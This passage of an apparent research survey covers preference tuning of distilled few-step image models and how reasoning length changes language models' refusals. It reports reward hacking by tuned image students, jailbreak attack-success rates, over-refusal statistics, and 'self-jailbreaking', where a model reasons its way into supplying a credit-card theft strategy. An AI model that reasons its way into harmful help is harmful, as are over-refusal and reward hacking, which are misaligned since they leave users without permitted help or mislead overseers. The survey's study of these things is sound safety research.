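|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| CLIP score (match with the prompt) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ImageReward | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

A four-step student and its teacher agree fairly well on which starting noises give bright pictures, but hardly at all on which give pictures people would prefer. Even the agreement on brightness has little to do with distillation. In a separate test on 12 prompts, a single step of the undistilled teacher predicted the brightness ranking of its finished pictures, with a correlation of 0.68 for FLUX and 0.91 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

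Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scorers, which can react to small details. Kim and Lee ranked starting noises by the images the same student made from them in one step and in four. The brightness rankings were almost identical, with agreement of 0.99 or above, but the learned scorers' rankings agreed only at 0.22 to 0.70. Going from one step to four therefore changes which starting noises score well with the learned scorers, even when the weights are fixed.

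The student may still have its teacher's average preference gain, but these findings matter for methods that choose the starting noise. On FLUX, the first noise for each prompt gave the teacher an average ImageReward of 0.24. Choosing among 32 noises by the ImageReward of the four-step student's images raised the teacher's average to 0.46, while choosing by the ImageReward of the teacher's own images would have given 1.23. A noise-choosing policy like the one at the end of the previous section would probably need retraining after distillation.

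### Tuning the teacher before distillation

Sauer and colleagues at Stability AI distilled Stable Diffusion 3 into a faster model called SD3-Turbo. Their method works on latents, the compressed form in which most image generators do their denoising. The student produces a latent, and the teacher network processes it after noise is added. Small discriminators attached to the teacher's internal layers learn to distinguish the student's latents from the teacher's. Their feedback depends more on overall structure when the added noise is strong and more on texture when it is weak. In the text-to-image experiments, the student trained only on images generated by the teacher, because these matched their prompts better than real photographs do.

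Before distilling, Sauer and colleagues tuned the teacher by training an adapter with Diffusion-DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected pictures. They used the tuned model as the student's starting point, as the teacher used by the discriminators, and as the generator of the training pictures. After distillation, they applied the same adapter to the student again. Sampled in one step, the resulting student won 56% of human comparisons against a student distilled without preference tuning.

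The tuning clearly had an effect, but we can't tell from the 56% win rate how much of the teacher's gain the student kept. For that we would need the tuned teacher's win rate over the untuned teacher at 50 steps, which Sauer and colleagues don't report. If that rate was also 56%, the student kept the whole gain. If it was 74%, the student kept a quarter, because 56% is six points above an even split and 74% is 24 points above.

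Applying the adapter a second time makes the result even harder to interpret, because there is no win rate for the student before the adapter was reapplied. Distillation may have removed part of the tuning, which the adapter then restored. Or people may simply prefer the images when the tuning is applied twice. Sauer and colleagues write that preference tuning had even more effect with several steps, but they support this with example images rather than win rates.

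Comparing SD3-Turbo with its teacher reveals more about what distillation loses. With four steps instead of 50, SD3-Turbo matched the teacher's image quality in human judgments but followed prompts slightly less well. It sometimes merged separate objects, got spatial descriptions wrong or ignored a negation. Measuring only image quality would have missed this loss, and following instructions is arguably the more important half of alignment for an image model.

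If a developer tunes the teacher after distilling the student, the student gets none of the tuning. Kim and Lee compared one untuned, distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its teacher before and after Flow-GRPO tuning. Tuning the teacher for text rendering changed its agreement with the student on brightness, contrast and similar statistics by no more than about 0.06. Tuning it on PickScore lowered the agreement by 0.14 to 0.23 on almost all of them. The size of this drop is uncertain because the comparisons before and after tuning used different noises and nearly all the PickScore prompts had appeared in the tuning data. Still, the student was a poorer substitute for the PickScore-tuned teacher than for the original.

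### Tuning a distilled model

If a developer tunes the student directly, it no longer matters whether the teacher's preference tuning carries over. This also takes less compute, since each training picture takes only four steps to generate. But most reinforcement learning methods for image models assume an instantaneous velocity, and they don't work correctly if a developer simply substitutes the average velocity.

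Advantage Weighted Matching, which trains on finished pictures mixed with fresh noise, and the related method DiffusionNFT show why. In effect, both move the network's prediction of the clean picture, $z_t - t\,v$, towards pictures that scored well and away from those that scored badly. When $v$ is the instantaneous velocity, the prediction is the average of all the finished pictures that could have produced the noisy one. Its differences from those pictures cancel on average, so the net direction depends on the rewards. When $v$ is the average velocity, the prediction is the single picture at the end of the path, and the differences no longer cancel.

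In the one-number example, pure noise contains no information about the number mixed into it, so the correct prediction is the overall average, 0. But combining a noise value of 2 with the average velocity gives a prediction of 2. Good and bad scores have opposite signs, which should cancel some of this error across a group of pictures, but the error can be large. In one DiffusionNFT run, *FewStepRL* recorded an average error size of 2.7 for each number in the latent, while the numbers themselves had a typical size of 1.06.

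The correction adds back the missing term, $(t-r)\,du/dt$. The training program can estimate it with two extra runs of the network at nearby noise levels. Alternatively, it can train a second network to supply the instantaneous velocity, as distribution matching does.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which the researchers had distilled with AnyFlow, a method that combines MeanFlow with distribution matching. Each training iteration generated 1,152 pictures in four steps. The reward was the sum of CLIP score, HPSv2 and PickScore, and HPSv3 was a separate check that training did not use. After 400 iterations the scores were:

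| Model | Training reward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, no reward tuning | 1.450 | 10.30 |
| Flow-GRPO, uncorrected | 1.438 | 9.62 |
| Flow-GRPO, corrected | 1.461 | 11.58 |
| DiffusionNFT, uncorrected | 1.440 | 11.79 |
| DiffusionNFT, corrected | 1.509 | 13.23 |

The uncorrected methods lowered the reward they were supposed to raise. Uncorrected DiffusionNFT still improved HPSv3, but correction helped on both measures. On GenEval2, a newer version of the GenEval benchmark, the corrected form of each method also reached a higher best score. For DiffusionNFT, the best scores were 0.411 with correction and 0.399 without, a smaller difference than the roughly 0.03 that the test can resolve. Each figure comes from a single training run.

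ReFL and FewStepOPSD, which follow the gradient of the reward, did better still, with training rewards of 1.62 and 1.64. They calculate how to change a picture to raise its score, and train the student to make that change. This requires a reward with a usable gradient, so they can't use text accuracy as measured by text-reading software. On video, where the gradient was available for only part of the reward and took a lot of computation, both ended slightly below the distilled model they started from.

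Tuning a student on one reward can also sharply lower its other scores. When the reward was text accuracy alone, a version of Advantage Weighted Matching that used a second network raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.94 in 200 iterations, but HPSv3 on the same prompts fell from 12.86 to 5.05 and ImageReward from 1.23 to 0.09. Corrected DiffusionNFT reached 0.85 accuracy after 100 iterations with less harm, though HPSv3 still fell to 10.64. These runs included only a weak penalty for moving away from the distilled model.

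### Why a long step is more sensitive to training

Flow-GRPO and related methods compute the ratio between a sampling step's probabilities before and after a change to the network, and stop reinforcing the step once this ratio leaves a narrow window around 1. In *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the probabilities change when a step is long.

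If training changes the network's velocity by $\Delta v$, the Gaussian for a stochastic step from noise level $t$ to $s$ keeps its width, but its centre shifts. Wu and colleagues define $G$ as the shift divided by the width, for a velocity change of size 1. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is then $\tfrac{1}{2}G^2\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2$.

The value of $G$ depends on how the sampler divides the noise at level $s$ between noise carried over from the previous picture and fresh random noise. More fresh noise widens the distribution, but it also changes how far the centre shifts. The best division gives

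$$G=\frac{\sqrt{(t-s)(t+s-2ts)}}{s}$$

With evenly spaced steps, a four-step sampler reaches noise level 0.25 from 0.5, and a 40-step sampler reaches it from 0.275. On the four-step sampler's longer step, a velocity change of 1 shifts the centre of the distribution by 0.333. The distribution's width is 0.236, so $G$ is about 1.41. On the 40-step sampler's shorter step, the shift is 0.047 and the width is 0.119, so $G$ is about 0.39. The same change to the network produces 13 times as much KL divergence on the longer step, so a KL penalty is 13 times as strict there. A much smaller change can also push the probability ratio out of its window.

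The formula already assumes the best division of noise, so choosing another sampler from the same family can't remove the difference. Wu and colleagues use that division and also divide the reward term by $G$ and the KL penalty by $G^2$ so that long steps don't dominate. The reweighting equalises gradient sizes but doesn't change the probability ratios.

On a four-step version of the image model Qwen-Image, the new method raised HPSv3 from 12.17 to 14.05, compared with 13.62 for Flow-GRPO and 13.90 for Flow-CPS, which uses the same noise division at every step. Without the reweighting of the reward term, the new method scored 13.61 and Flow-CPS 13.69, so the noise formula was not enough by itself to beat Flow-CPS. In a small blind comparison, five people judged 20 pairs of images and gave the new method 58 of 100 overall votes against Flow-CPS, a margin that could be chance. The advantage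 was larger on a four-step video model, where the general HPSv3 score rose from 4.13 to 9.24, compared with 8.15 for Flow-CPS.

All these models used four steps in both training and testing. The results help a developer who tunes at the deployment budget, but they don't show what happens when that budget changes.

### Giving a four-step model more steps

*FewStepRL* reports that test for models tuned with four steps, sampling them with 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps on the same 256 prompts and with the same random seed. The researchers also tested the AnyFlow model that all the tuning runs started from, which had been distilled but not yet reward-tuned. It got clearly worse with more steps, although AnyFlow's designers meant it to work at any step count. Between 4 and 32 steps, its ImageReward fell from 1.11 to 1.02, its GenEval2 score from 0.363 to 0.320, and its HPSv3 score by 17%.

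The tuned models' scores changed less. Scores on the three parts of the training reward stayed nearly flat, and HPSv3 changed by between +1% and −7% for six of the seven models. It fell 13% for the seventh, the few-step version of Flow-GRPO.

We can calculate retained gain because the untuned AnyFlow model was also tested, scoring 10.30 with four steps and about 8.55 with 32. The gains in the table are differences from those scores. "Own velocity" means that the method estimates the instantaneous velocity from the student itself, and "second network" means that an auxiliary network supplies it.

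| Tuning method | HPSv3, 4 steps | HPSv3, 32 steps | Gain, 4 steps | Gain, 32 steps | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO version | 11.58 | 10.09 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 120% |
| Advantage Weighted Matching, own velocity | 12.30 | 11.85 | 2.00 | 3.30 | 165% |
| Advantage Weighted Matching, second network | 13.10 | 12.77 | 2.80 | 4.22 | 151% |
| DiffusionNFT, own velocity | 13.26 | 12.85 | 2.96 | 4.30 | 145% |
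| DiffusionNFT, second network | 13.49 | 13.13 | 3.19 | 4.58 | 144% |
| FewStepOPSD | 13.06 | 13.19 | 2.76 | 4.64 | 168% |
| ReFL | 13.80 | 12.87 | 3.50 | 4.32 | 123% |

Every method's gain over the untuned model grew with extra steps. The tuned models didn't improve, and most got slightly worse, but the untuned model got worse faster. Someone who looked only at ReFL's score might blame the tuning for its 7% loss, but the underlying distilled model lost 17%. The paper also attributes the decline to the distilled model rather than to reinforcement learning.

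The reason tuning made the students steadier is less obvious. The paper suggests that their four-step pictures may have settled into patterns that the reward models score highly, possibly including patterns that exploit the four-step sampler. If so, some of the stability is a side effect of reward hacking. HPSv3 was not part of the training reward, but it is also a model of human preference and may share some biases with the reward models used in training.

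Some bad failures also don't show up in the averages. On one prompt involving text, a DiffusionNFT model's picture degraded to little more than lettering at 32 steps. The picture's HPSv3 score fell from 12.18 to 0.32, while its CLIP score, which was part of the training reward, rose from 0.275 to 0.324. Other pictures looked cleaner with eight or 16 steps than with four. The researchers selected these examples, so we can't tell from them how common either outcome is.

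### Tuning during distillation

Chen and colleagues first distil SDXL into a four-step student, then alternate preference updates with further distillation updates. The distillation updates pull the student's pictures towards the teacher's distribution, much as a KL penalty would.

Chen and colleagues designed the preference updates to avoid a particular form of reward hacking. Most reward models can score only clean pictures. If a training method sends the reward's gradient back through only the final, low-noise steps, it can't change the picture's layout, which is settled earlier. The student instead learns to raise its score by changing colours, smoothness and texture. Chen and colleagues blame this for the overexposed, oil-painting look of Hyper-SDXL, an earlier reward-tuned student, which nonetheless had the highest ImageReward score in their comparison. Methods such as Flow-GRPO also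 score only the finished picture but use that score to train the earlier steps too.

A similar pattern may have appeared in *FewStepRL*. FewStepOPSD trains mostly at low noise levels. Between iterations 100 and 400, its training reward rose from 1.57 to 1.64, while its score from a separate aesthetic model fell from 6.09 to 5.91.

Chen and colleagues instead use a reward model that can score noisy latents. At the two noisiest of the four steps, the student draws four candidates from the same starting latent. The best and worst form a preference pair, and training makes the best more probable relative to the worst. At these noise levels the candidates still differ in layout, so the reward can influence the picture's composition.

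Their ablations give this design only modest support. The table includes HPSv2 and MPS, two further models of human preference.

| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | MPS | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student, no preference training | 0.951 | 0.2322 | 0.296 | 12.67 | – |
| Preference training after distillation | 0.980 | 0.2345 | 0.288 | 12.69 | 5.0 |
| Both together, noisiest steps only | 0.981 | 0.2345 | 0.290 | 12.76 | 4.8 |
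| Both together, all noise levels | 0.942 | 0.2331 | 0.293 | 12.80 | 7.3 |
| Final version | 1.000 | 0.2346 | 0.293 | 12.81 | 12.0 |

Compressing the model and tuning it on preferences at the same time was barely better than tuning it afterwards, for about the same computing time. Restricting preference training to the noisiest steps raised scores on ImageReward and PickScore but lowered them on HPSv2 and MPS. The final version trained for longer and added a discriminator that compares pictures with real photographs, so its higher scores can't be attributed to joint training alone. HPSv2 ended below its starting value in every case, which suggests that joint training at most reduced over-optimisation.

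These experiments all used four-step sampling for the student. They show that a developer can add preference tuning without a separate training stage, but they don't test how the finished model behaves with two steps or 20.

### Concept erasure and distillation

Concept erasure is the nearest equivalent, for image models, of training a language model to refuse. Developers change the weights so that the model no longer draws something, such as nudity or a particular person. The experiments above measured preference, prompt-following and image statistics, so they don't show whether an erasure in the teacher would survive in the student. There is some reason to expect the result to differ between methods, because they train the student differently.

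Sauer and colleagues trained their text-to-image student only on images its teacher had generated. If a concept has been erased from the teacher and the teacher never generates it, those images contain no examples of it. The student could still generate the concept in response to prompts that training didn't cover, especially if it started from weights from before the erasure. A student that also trains on real photographs, as Chen and colleagues' does, could also learn the concept from those photographs unless the developers remove it from them.

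Developers could also try to transfer an erasure between models as an adapter. Sauer and colleagues trained a preference adapter on the many-step teacher, and it still improved the student when they applied it after distillation. So a weight change learned at one step count can have a similar effect at another, at least for preference. This result doesn't show whether an adapter trained on a student would also work on its teacher.

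Average scores can hide rare failures, so developers who want to test an erasure would have to measure how often the erased concept appears at each step count they intend to offer. They would have to give the teacher and the student the same prompts, including some written to get around the erasure.

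## Reasoning length and the decision to refuse

Switching off a language model's reasoning, cutting it short or prolonging it usually doesn't change which harmful requests the model refuses. In some models, though, it reverses the decision for up to 30% of requests. Most of the open models tested comply with more requests, both harmful and harmless, as they reason longer. One model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, refuses more of both.

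### Two expectations about longer reasoning

A model that answers directly has to commit to refusing or helping in its first few words, which are typically either an apology or the start of the requested help. According to Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, a reasoning model could decide before it starts reasoning, at any point during the reasoning, or when it turns to the final answer.

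OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The model first learns from examples of recalling and applying the rules, and then reinforcement learning rewards it according to the verdicts of a judge model. If this works as intended, a model with more room to reason should recognise more harmful requests and also notice more often when a request only looks harmful. Cutting the reasoning short would remove the step in which the model checks the rules.

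Longer reasoning could instead make a model less safe by giving it room to find an excuse to comply. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes a model that was asked for a strategy to steal shoppers' credit card details. Its reasoning included a statement that this was a serious crime, followed by a suggestion that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although the request didn't mention security testing. The model then supplied the strategy. If this is common, a shorter reasoning budget should make a model safer.

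### Reasoning switched on and off

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) compared the two expectations on four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts to measure attack success and 2,885 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to measure over-refusal. Four classifiers judged each final answer without seeing the reasoning. Where the researchers needed a single verdict, they counted an answer as a refusal if at least three classifiers judged it to be one.

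Of the 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 came from the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and 500 were adversarial prompts that experts had written about national security and public safety. Ri and colleagues chose adversarial prompts because the stronger models already refuse most plain requests, which leaves little room to measure a change. The table also gives attack success on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of plain harmful requests. All the rates are for the models' normal reasoning length.

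| Model | Attack success, main set | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal | Effect of switching reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 30.1% | 6.0% | More compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 17.3% | 21.2% | More compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 11.1% | 38.5% | More compliance |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 10.4% | 44.9% | More refusal |

To fill the last column, Ri and colleagues drew 32 answers to every prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same outcome, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. Where the outcome changed, reasoning mostly moved each model along the trade-off between attack success and over-refusal, and no model improved on both. With reasoning on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to refuse fewer harmless requests but comply with more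 harmful ones, while GPT-OSS did the reverse. Someone who measured only attack success would therefore have concluded that reasoning makes GPT-OSS safer and the other three more dangerous.

Ri and colleagues take the small number of changes as a sign that reasoning has little influence. For a safety test, however, a change in 30% of prompts is a lot. Comparing majorities can also hide large shifts. A prompt refused 31 times out of 32 without reasoning and 17 times out of 32 with it would count as unchanged, even though the chance of a harmful answer rose from 3% to 47%. The researchers therefore also counted every shift in the refusal rate, however small, and found much the same pattern, with Phi-4 a mild exception.

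Other comparisons conflict on whether reasoning makes models more or less safe, even within one model family. Qwen3 models have a switch for reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the weights. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested both modes on 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak queries. Switching reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion, and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion. But *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer, and that only the smallest, at 0.6 billion parameters, and the largest, at 235 billion, became riskier. *SafeRBench* graded how risky and how usable each answer was, as well as whether the model refused, while the other study used a single classifier to label each answer safe or harmful.

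A model may still reason when its reasoning mode is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on problems from a mathematics contest with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Some of the reasoning had moved into the answer. If the same happens with harmful requests, on/off comparisons understate the effect of reasoning.

*One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, agrees with most of Ri and colleagues' results. It tested three newer models that accept images as well as text, two from the Qwen3.5 family and one Gemma 4 model. Attack success was 14.3 to 21.8 percentage points higher with reasoning on. Between 24.7% and 30.8% of harmful inputs got a safe answer in one mode and an unsafe one in the other. Failures that occurred only with reasoning on were 3.8 to 5.9 times as common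 as failures that occurred only with it off, but on these figures reasoning still prevented an unsafe answer to roughly one harmful input in twenty.

### Reasoning cut short or prolonged

Tests that switch reasoning on or off compare only two points. Ri and colleagues also cut off each model's reasoning at different fractions of its natural length and made it answer from there. With more reasoning, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS complied with fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. A company that lowered Qwen3-8B's reasoning budget to save money should therefore expect fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals. Lowering GPT-OSS-20B's budget would lead to more harmful answers.

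Using budget forcing without the added "Wait" to prolong the reasoning barely changed either rate. We can infer little from this about models trained to reason for longer, though, because a model forced to continue after finishing its argument may have nothing new to add.

For DeepSeek's R1 models, forced continuation did have an effect. *SafeChain* (2025) compared default reasoning with no reasoning, shortened reasoning and forced longer reasoning. All three alternatives were safer than the default, and no reasoning was safest. The pattern fits neither expectation, since both shortening and lengthening the reasoning helped. The paper suggests that without reasoning the model falls back on an existing tendency to refuse. It also hypothesizes, with an example response as support, that a longer trace lets the model reflect on what it has written.

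### How early the outcome is settled

Changing the length of the reasoning leaves most outcomes unchanged. Ri and colleagues argue that this is because the outcome is largely settled before the model writes any visible reasoning. They tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The probe takes the last layer's activations at the first token of the reasoning, compressed to 100 numbers, and predicts whether the final answer will be a refusal. They always scored the probe on prompts left out of its training.

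The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen case that ended in refusal than to one that ended in compliance, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When its scores were converted into yes-or-no predictions, the probe was right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliances weighted equally. A similar classifier given only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at positions within the prompt. These probes predicted poorly until close to the end of the prompt, where their accuracy rose sharply.

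The probe shows that the outcome is predictable from the prompt, but it may not yet be decided. If a model always worked through its rules when asked about explosives, and always refused as a result, a probe could predict those refusals perfectly from the prompt even though they depended on the reasoning. Ri and colleagues accept that an early decision is not a fault when a prompt is clear-cut, and they ran further tests to see what the reasoning contributes.

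In one of these they sampled eight reasoning traces per prompt, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and drew eight final answers from every cut trace. Let $q_{m,B}$ be the share of refusals among the eight answers drawn from trace $m$ when it is cut at a fraction $B$. The continuation variance is

$$\text{Continuation variance}(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,4\,q_{m,B}\,(1-q_{m,B})\,\big]$$

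The value is 0 if all the answers from each cut trace agree, and 1 if they always split evenly. Answers decided by tossing a coin would average 0.875, because eight tosses usually don't split exactly in half. In every model the value was already below 0.2 when the cut left only 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further with later cuts. A value of about 0.2 could mean that 95% of the answers from every trace agree, or that most traces always give the same answer while nearly a quarter still give answers as random as coin tosses.

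The formula compares only answers drawn from the same cut. If a model always refused after 20% of its reasoning and always complied after all of it, the continuation variance would be zero at both points. Ri and colleagues describe drawing final answers from the cut traces, which suggests that the model answered immediately, without finishing its reasoning. If so, low variance shows that a short piece of reasoning is enough to fix the answer given at that moment. Later reasoning could still change the answer, and the test with shortened reasoning suggests that some answers do change.

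Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning from each cut. They used 1,946 prompts from standard benchmarks, some plainly harmful and some borderline. They generated five reasoning traces for each prompt and five answers for each trace. In all four models they tested, answers that shared a trace varied much less than answers that shared only a prompt. On some prompts, one trace always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, so the outcome for those prompts can't have been fixed before the reasoning began.

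They then took 32 such prompts for each of two models and looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome became fixed. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning, the first sentence often fixed it. Given a request for a lesson in identity theft, the model refused all 15 times when its reasoning opened with a statement that someone was asking how to do this, but complied almost every time when it opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might". In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually over the whole trace. One would hope for this after deliberative alignment, but GPT-OSS is also larger than the Llama model and went through reinforcement learning, so its safety training may not be the cause.

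### Does the text of the reasoning matter?

Reasoning traces often look like deliberation, with the model leaning towards refusal, then compliance, then back again. Ri and colleagues checked whether these changes of direction affect the answer. They generated four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and had three other language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of traces changed direction at least once. For each change, they drew 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the change and 100 from the trace as it stood after.

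Between 71% and 92% of the turns made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. A model could write that a request was illegal and that it should refuse, then comply exactly as often as before. But when a turn did have a significant effect, the refusal rate moved in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time.

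Ri and colleagues tested nine published methods meant to make models consider the rules as they reason. Three intervene during the reasoning and six retrain the model. None lowered both attack success and over-refusal on any of the four models. The simplest method begins the reasoning with the words "Let's think about safety first." On Olmo, this cut attack success from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. Retraining with STAR-1, which uses 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS, raising attack success from 26.5% to 71.7% and cutting over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%.

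Requiring both rates to fall is a strict test, and some of these changes were better trades than others. Olmo refused harmful prompts 8 percentage points more often than harmless ones without the safety reminder, and 20 points more often with it. The reminder may have made Olmo somewhat better at telling them apart, although moving along a single trade-off curve can also widen the difference. On Phi-4 the reminder was plainly harmful, since the model ended up refusing 72% of harmless prompts and only 68% of harmful ones.

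A general instruction to reason seems to have even less effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt changed the rate of false refusals only slightly and in no consistent direction across four model families.

### Predicting the answer from part of the reasoning

An earlier study, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), found that the outcome becomes clear more slowly. The researchers used plain harmful requests, mainly the 313 in StrongREJECT, and gave models reasoning budgets of 500 to 8,000 tokens, although the datasets they list stop at 4,000. They removed sentences one at a time from the end of each trace and had the model answer again after every cut. They then used a probe on the activations to predict whether the answer would be safe.

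They scored the probe with F1, which combines the share of answers it labels safe that really are safe with the share of all safe answers it finds. Random guessing scored about 27 out of 100. When predicting the safety of the answer that would follow the complete reasoning, the probe scored about 50 with none of the reasoning available and 75 to 80 with all of it, rising steadily in between. The activations therefore contained useful information at the start, as Ri and colleagues also found, but a good deal more later on.

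The steady rise in the probe's score was almost identical with budgets of 500 and 4,000 tokens. The halfway point is about 16 sentences into a 500-token trace and about 120 into a 4,000-token trace. If the decision was always settled within the first 16 sentences, the probe should have come close to its best score early in the longer traces, but it didn't. This suggests that the decision stays unsettled for longer with a larger budget. The score could also have risen because the signal became easier to detect, without the decision changing. In Ri and colleagues' models, the activations that led to refusal and to compliance were far apart at the start of the reasoning, closer together in the middle and far apart again at the end.

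The steady rise also depended on the model. Chan and colleagues found it in the s1.1 models, successors to the model Muennighoff and colleagues used to introduce budget forcing, but scores levelled off in models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. One of those was the Llama model whose opening sentence often determined the outcome in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests.

Both groups found that the text of the reasoning poorly predicted the answer. With 500-token traces from the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, the probe scored 69 on StrongREJECT, while GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text, scored 52. Seven graduate students who read a smaller sample averaged 52 if they had studied labelled examples first and 57 if they hadn't. Several said that the model could call a request harmful in its trace and still comply in its answer.

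### Models that reason themselves out of refusing

Yong and Bach studied how training a safe model to reason about mathematics or code affects its refusals. They tested nine reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongREJECT's plain requests, always with 500 reasoning tokens. Attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% after reasoning training.

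The training data contained nothing obviously harmful. s1.1 was trained on 1,000 science and puzzle problems, in which Yong and Bach found none of the common excuses, such as "hypothetical" or "maybe the user". The three models they tested could still recognize harmful requests, classifying 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe when asked directly.

Yong and Bach call it self-jailbreaking when a model recognises that a request is harmful and then reasons its way to complying. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful requests that succeeded involved at least one sentence of reasoning justifying compliance. The remaining harmful answers came without any such justification, so self-jailbreaking can't account for the whole increase in harmful answers.

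To test whether the excuses have an effect, the researchers examined 102 cases from the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model. They measured two directions in the model's activations, one associated with complying and the other with perceiving a request as harmful. An excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. When the researchers regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, both scores stayed almost unchanged. Strengthening the harmfulness direction after an excuse also brought back refusals. These results show that the excuses change the model's internal state and that this state affects the answer. However, the experiments don't measure how many harmful answers would disappear if the model had a smaller reasoning budget.

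The rise from under 5% to at least 60% is a difference between two sets of weights, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the budget either. The reasoning-trained s1.1 model already scored much higher on the compliance direction at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Training had therefore already made it more willing to comply, and the excuses in its reasoning added to that. Yong and Bach argue that *SafeChain*'s safest setting worked because a model can't make excuses without reasoning, but this doesn't explain why forcing longer reasoning also helped.

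A small amount of safety training reversed most of the damage. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to s1.1's 1,000 training problems, and the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9% with no loss of accuracy in mathematics or science. In about 37% of the traces that ended in a safe answer, the retrained model refused even though its reasoning still contained excuses for complying.

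### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between "the outcome is settled early" and "models reason themselves into complying" comes from comparing different things. Ri and colleagues' probe compares prompts with one another, so it can do well by learning which requests usually end in refusal, and most requests in any large collection have a usual outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose prompts without one, and there the reasoning made the difference. A model can therefore be highly predictable across thousands of prompts and still depend on its reasoning when a prompt has no usual outcome. Those prompts are also where a change of budget is most likely to turn a refusal into an answer.

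A model that is already inclined to comply may produce excuses because of that inclination, so an excuse in its reasoning doesn't prove that it decided late. Yong and Bach's measurement at the end of the prompt supports this, as do the excuses that their retrained model wrote before refusing. But their experiments with regenerated sentences show that excuses also have some effect of their own. Ri and colleagues likewise found that a minority of turns in the reasoning changed the answer.

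Training history probably explains most of what remains. The models that Chan and colleagues and Yong and Bach studied had received no safety training after they learned to reason, and 50 examples were enough to change one of them completely. GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety policies, and it is the only one of Ri and colleagues' four models that refuses more as it reasons longer. Deliberative alignment would predict this for harmful requests, but not for the harmless ones that the model also refuses more often. Because the comparison includes only one model of this kind, we can't separate the effect of its safety training from that of its other differences. Developers can also vary reasoning length during safety training, as *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes for targets of 1 to 4,000 tokens, but Ri and colleagues' results come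 from ordinary versions of the four models, which were not trained this way.

None of these tests includes the largest commercial models, and counting refusals may be a poor measure for some of them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking to give safe completions, which are answers that help as much as they safely can. A longer reasoning budget might change how much dangerous detail such an answer contains without changing whether a classifier counts it as a refusal.

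## Reasoning length and resistance to adversarial prompts

Some users try to talk a model out of its safety training, and some web pages and documents contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted to take control of any model that reads them. Longer reasoning usually helps a model resist prompt injections, as long as the model has a clear rule to follow and can still make sense of what it is reading. It protects less reliably against harmful requests, and it can increase the danger if the attacker can read the reasoning or if the model can act before it finishes reasoning. Ri and colleagues found that refusals are determined early, but that doesn't settle how longer reasoning affects resistance to attacks, because they used fixed sets of prompts and did not directly study attacks on safety training.

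### More reasoning against clear rules

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded. Both models date from September 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. The usual defence, adversarial training, exposes a model to attacks while it learns, so developers have to guess what attackers will try. Zaremba and colleagues did no such training for these tasks and only let the models reason for longer.

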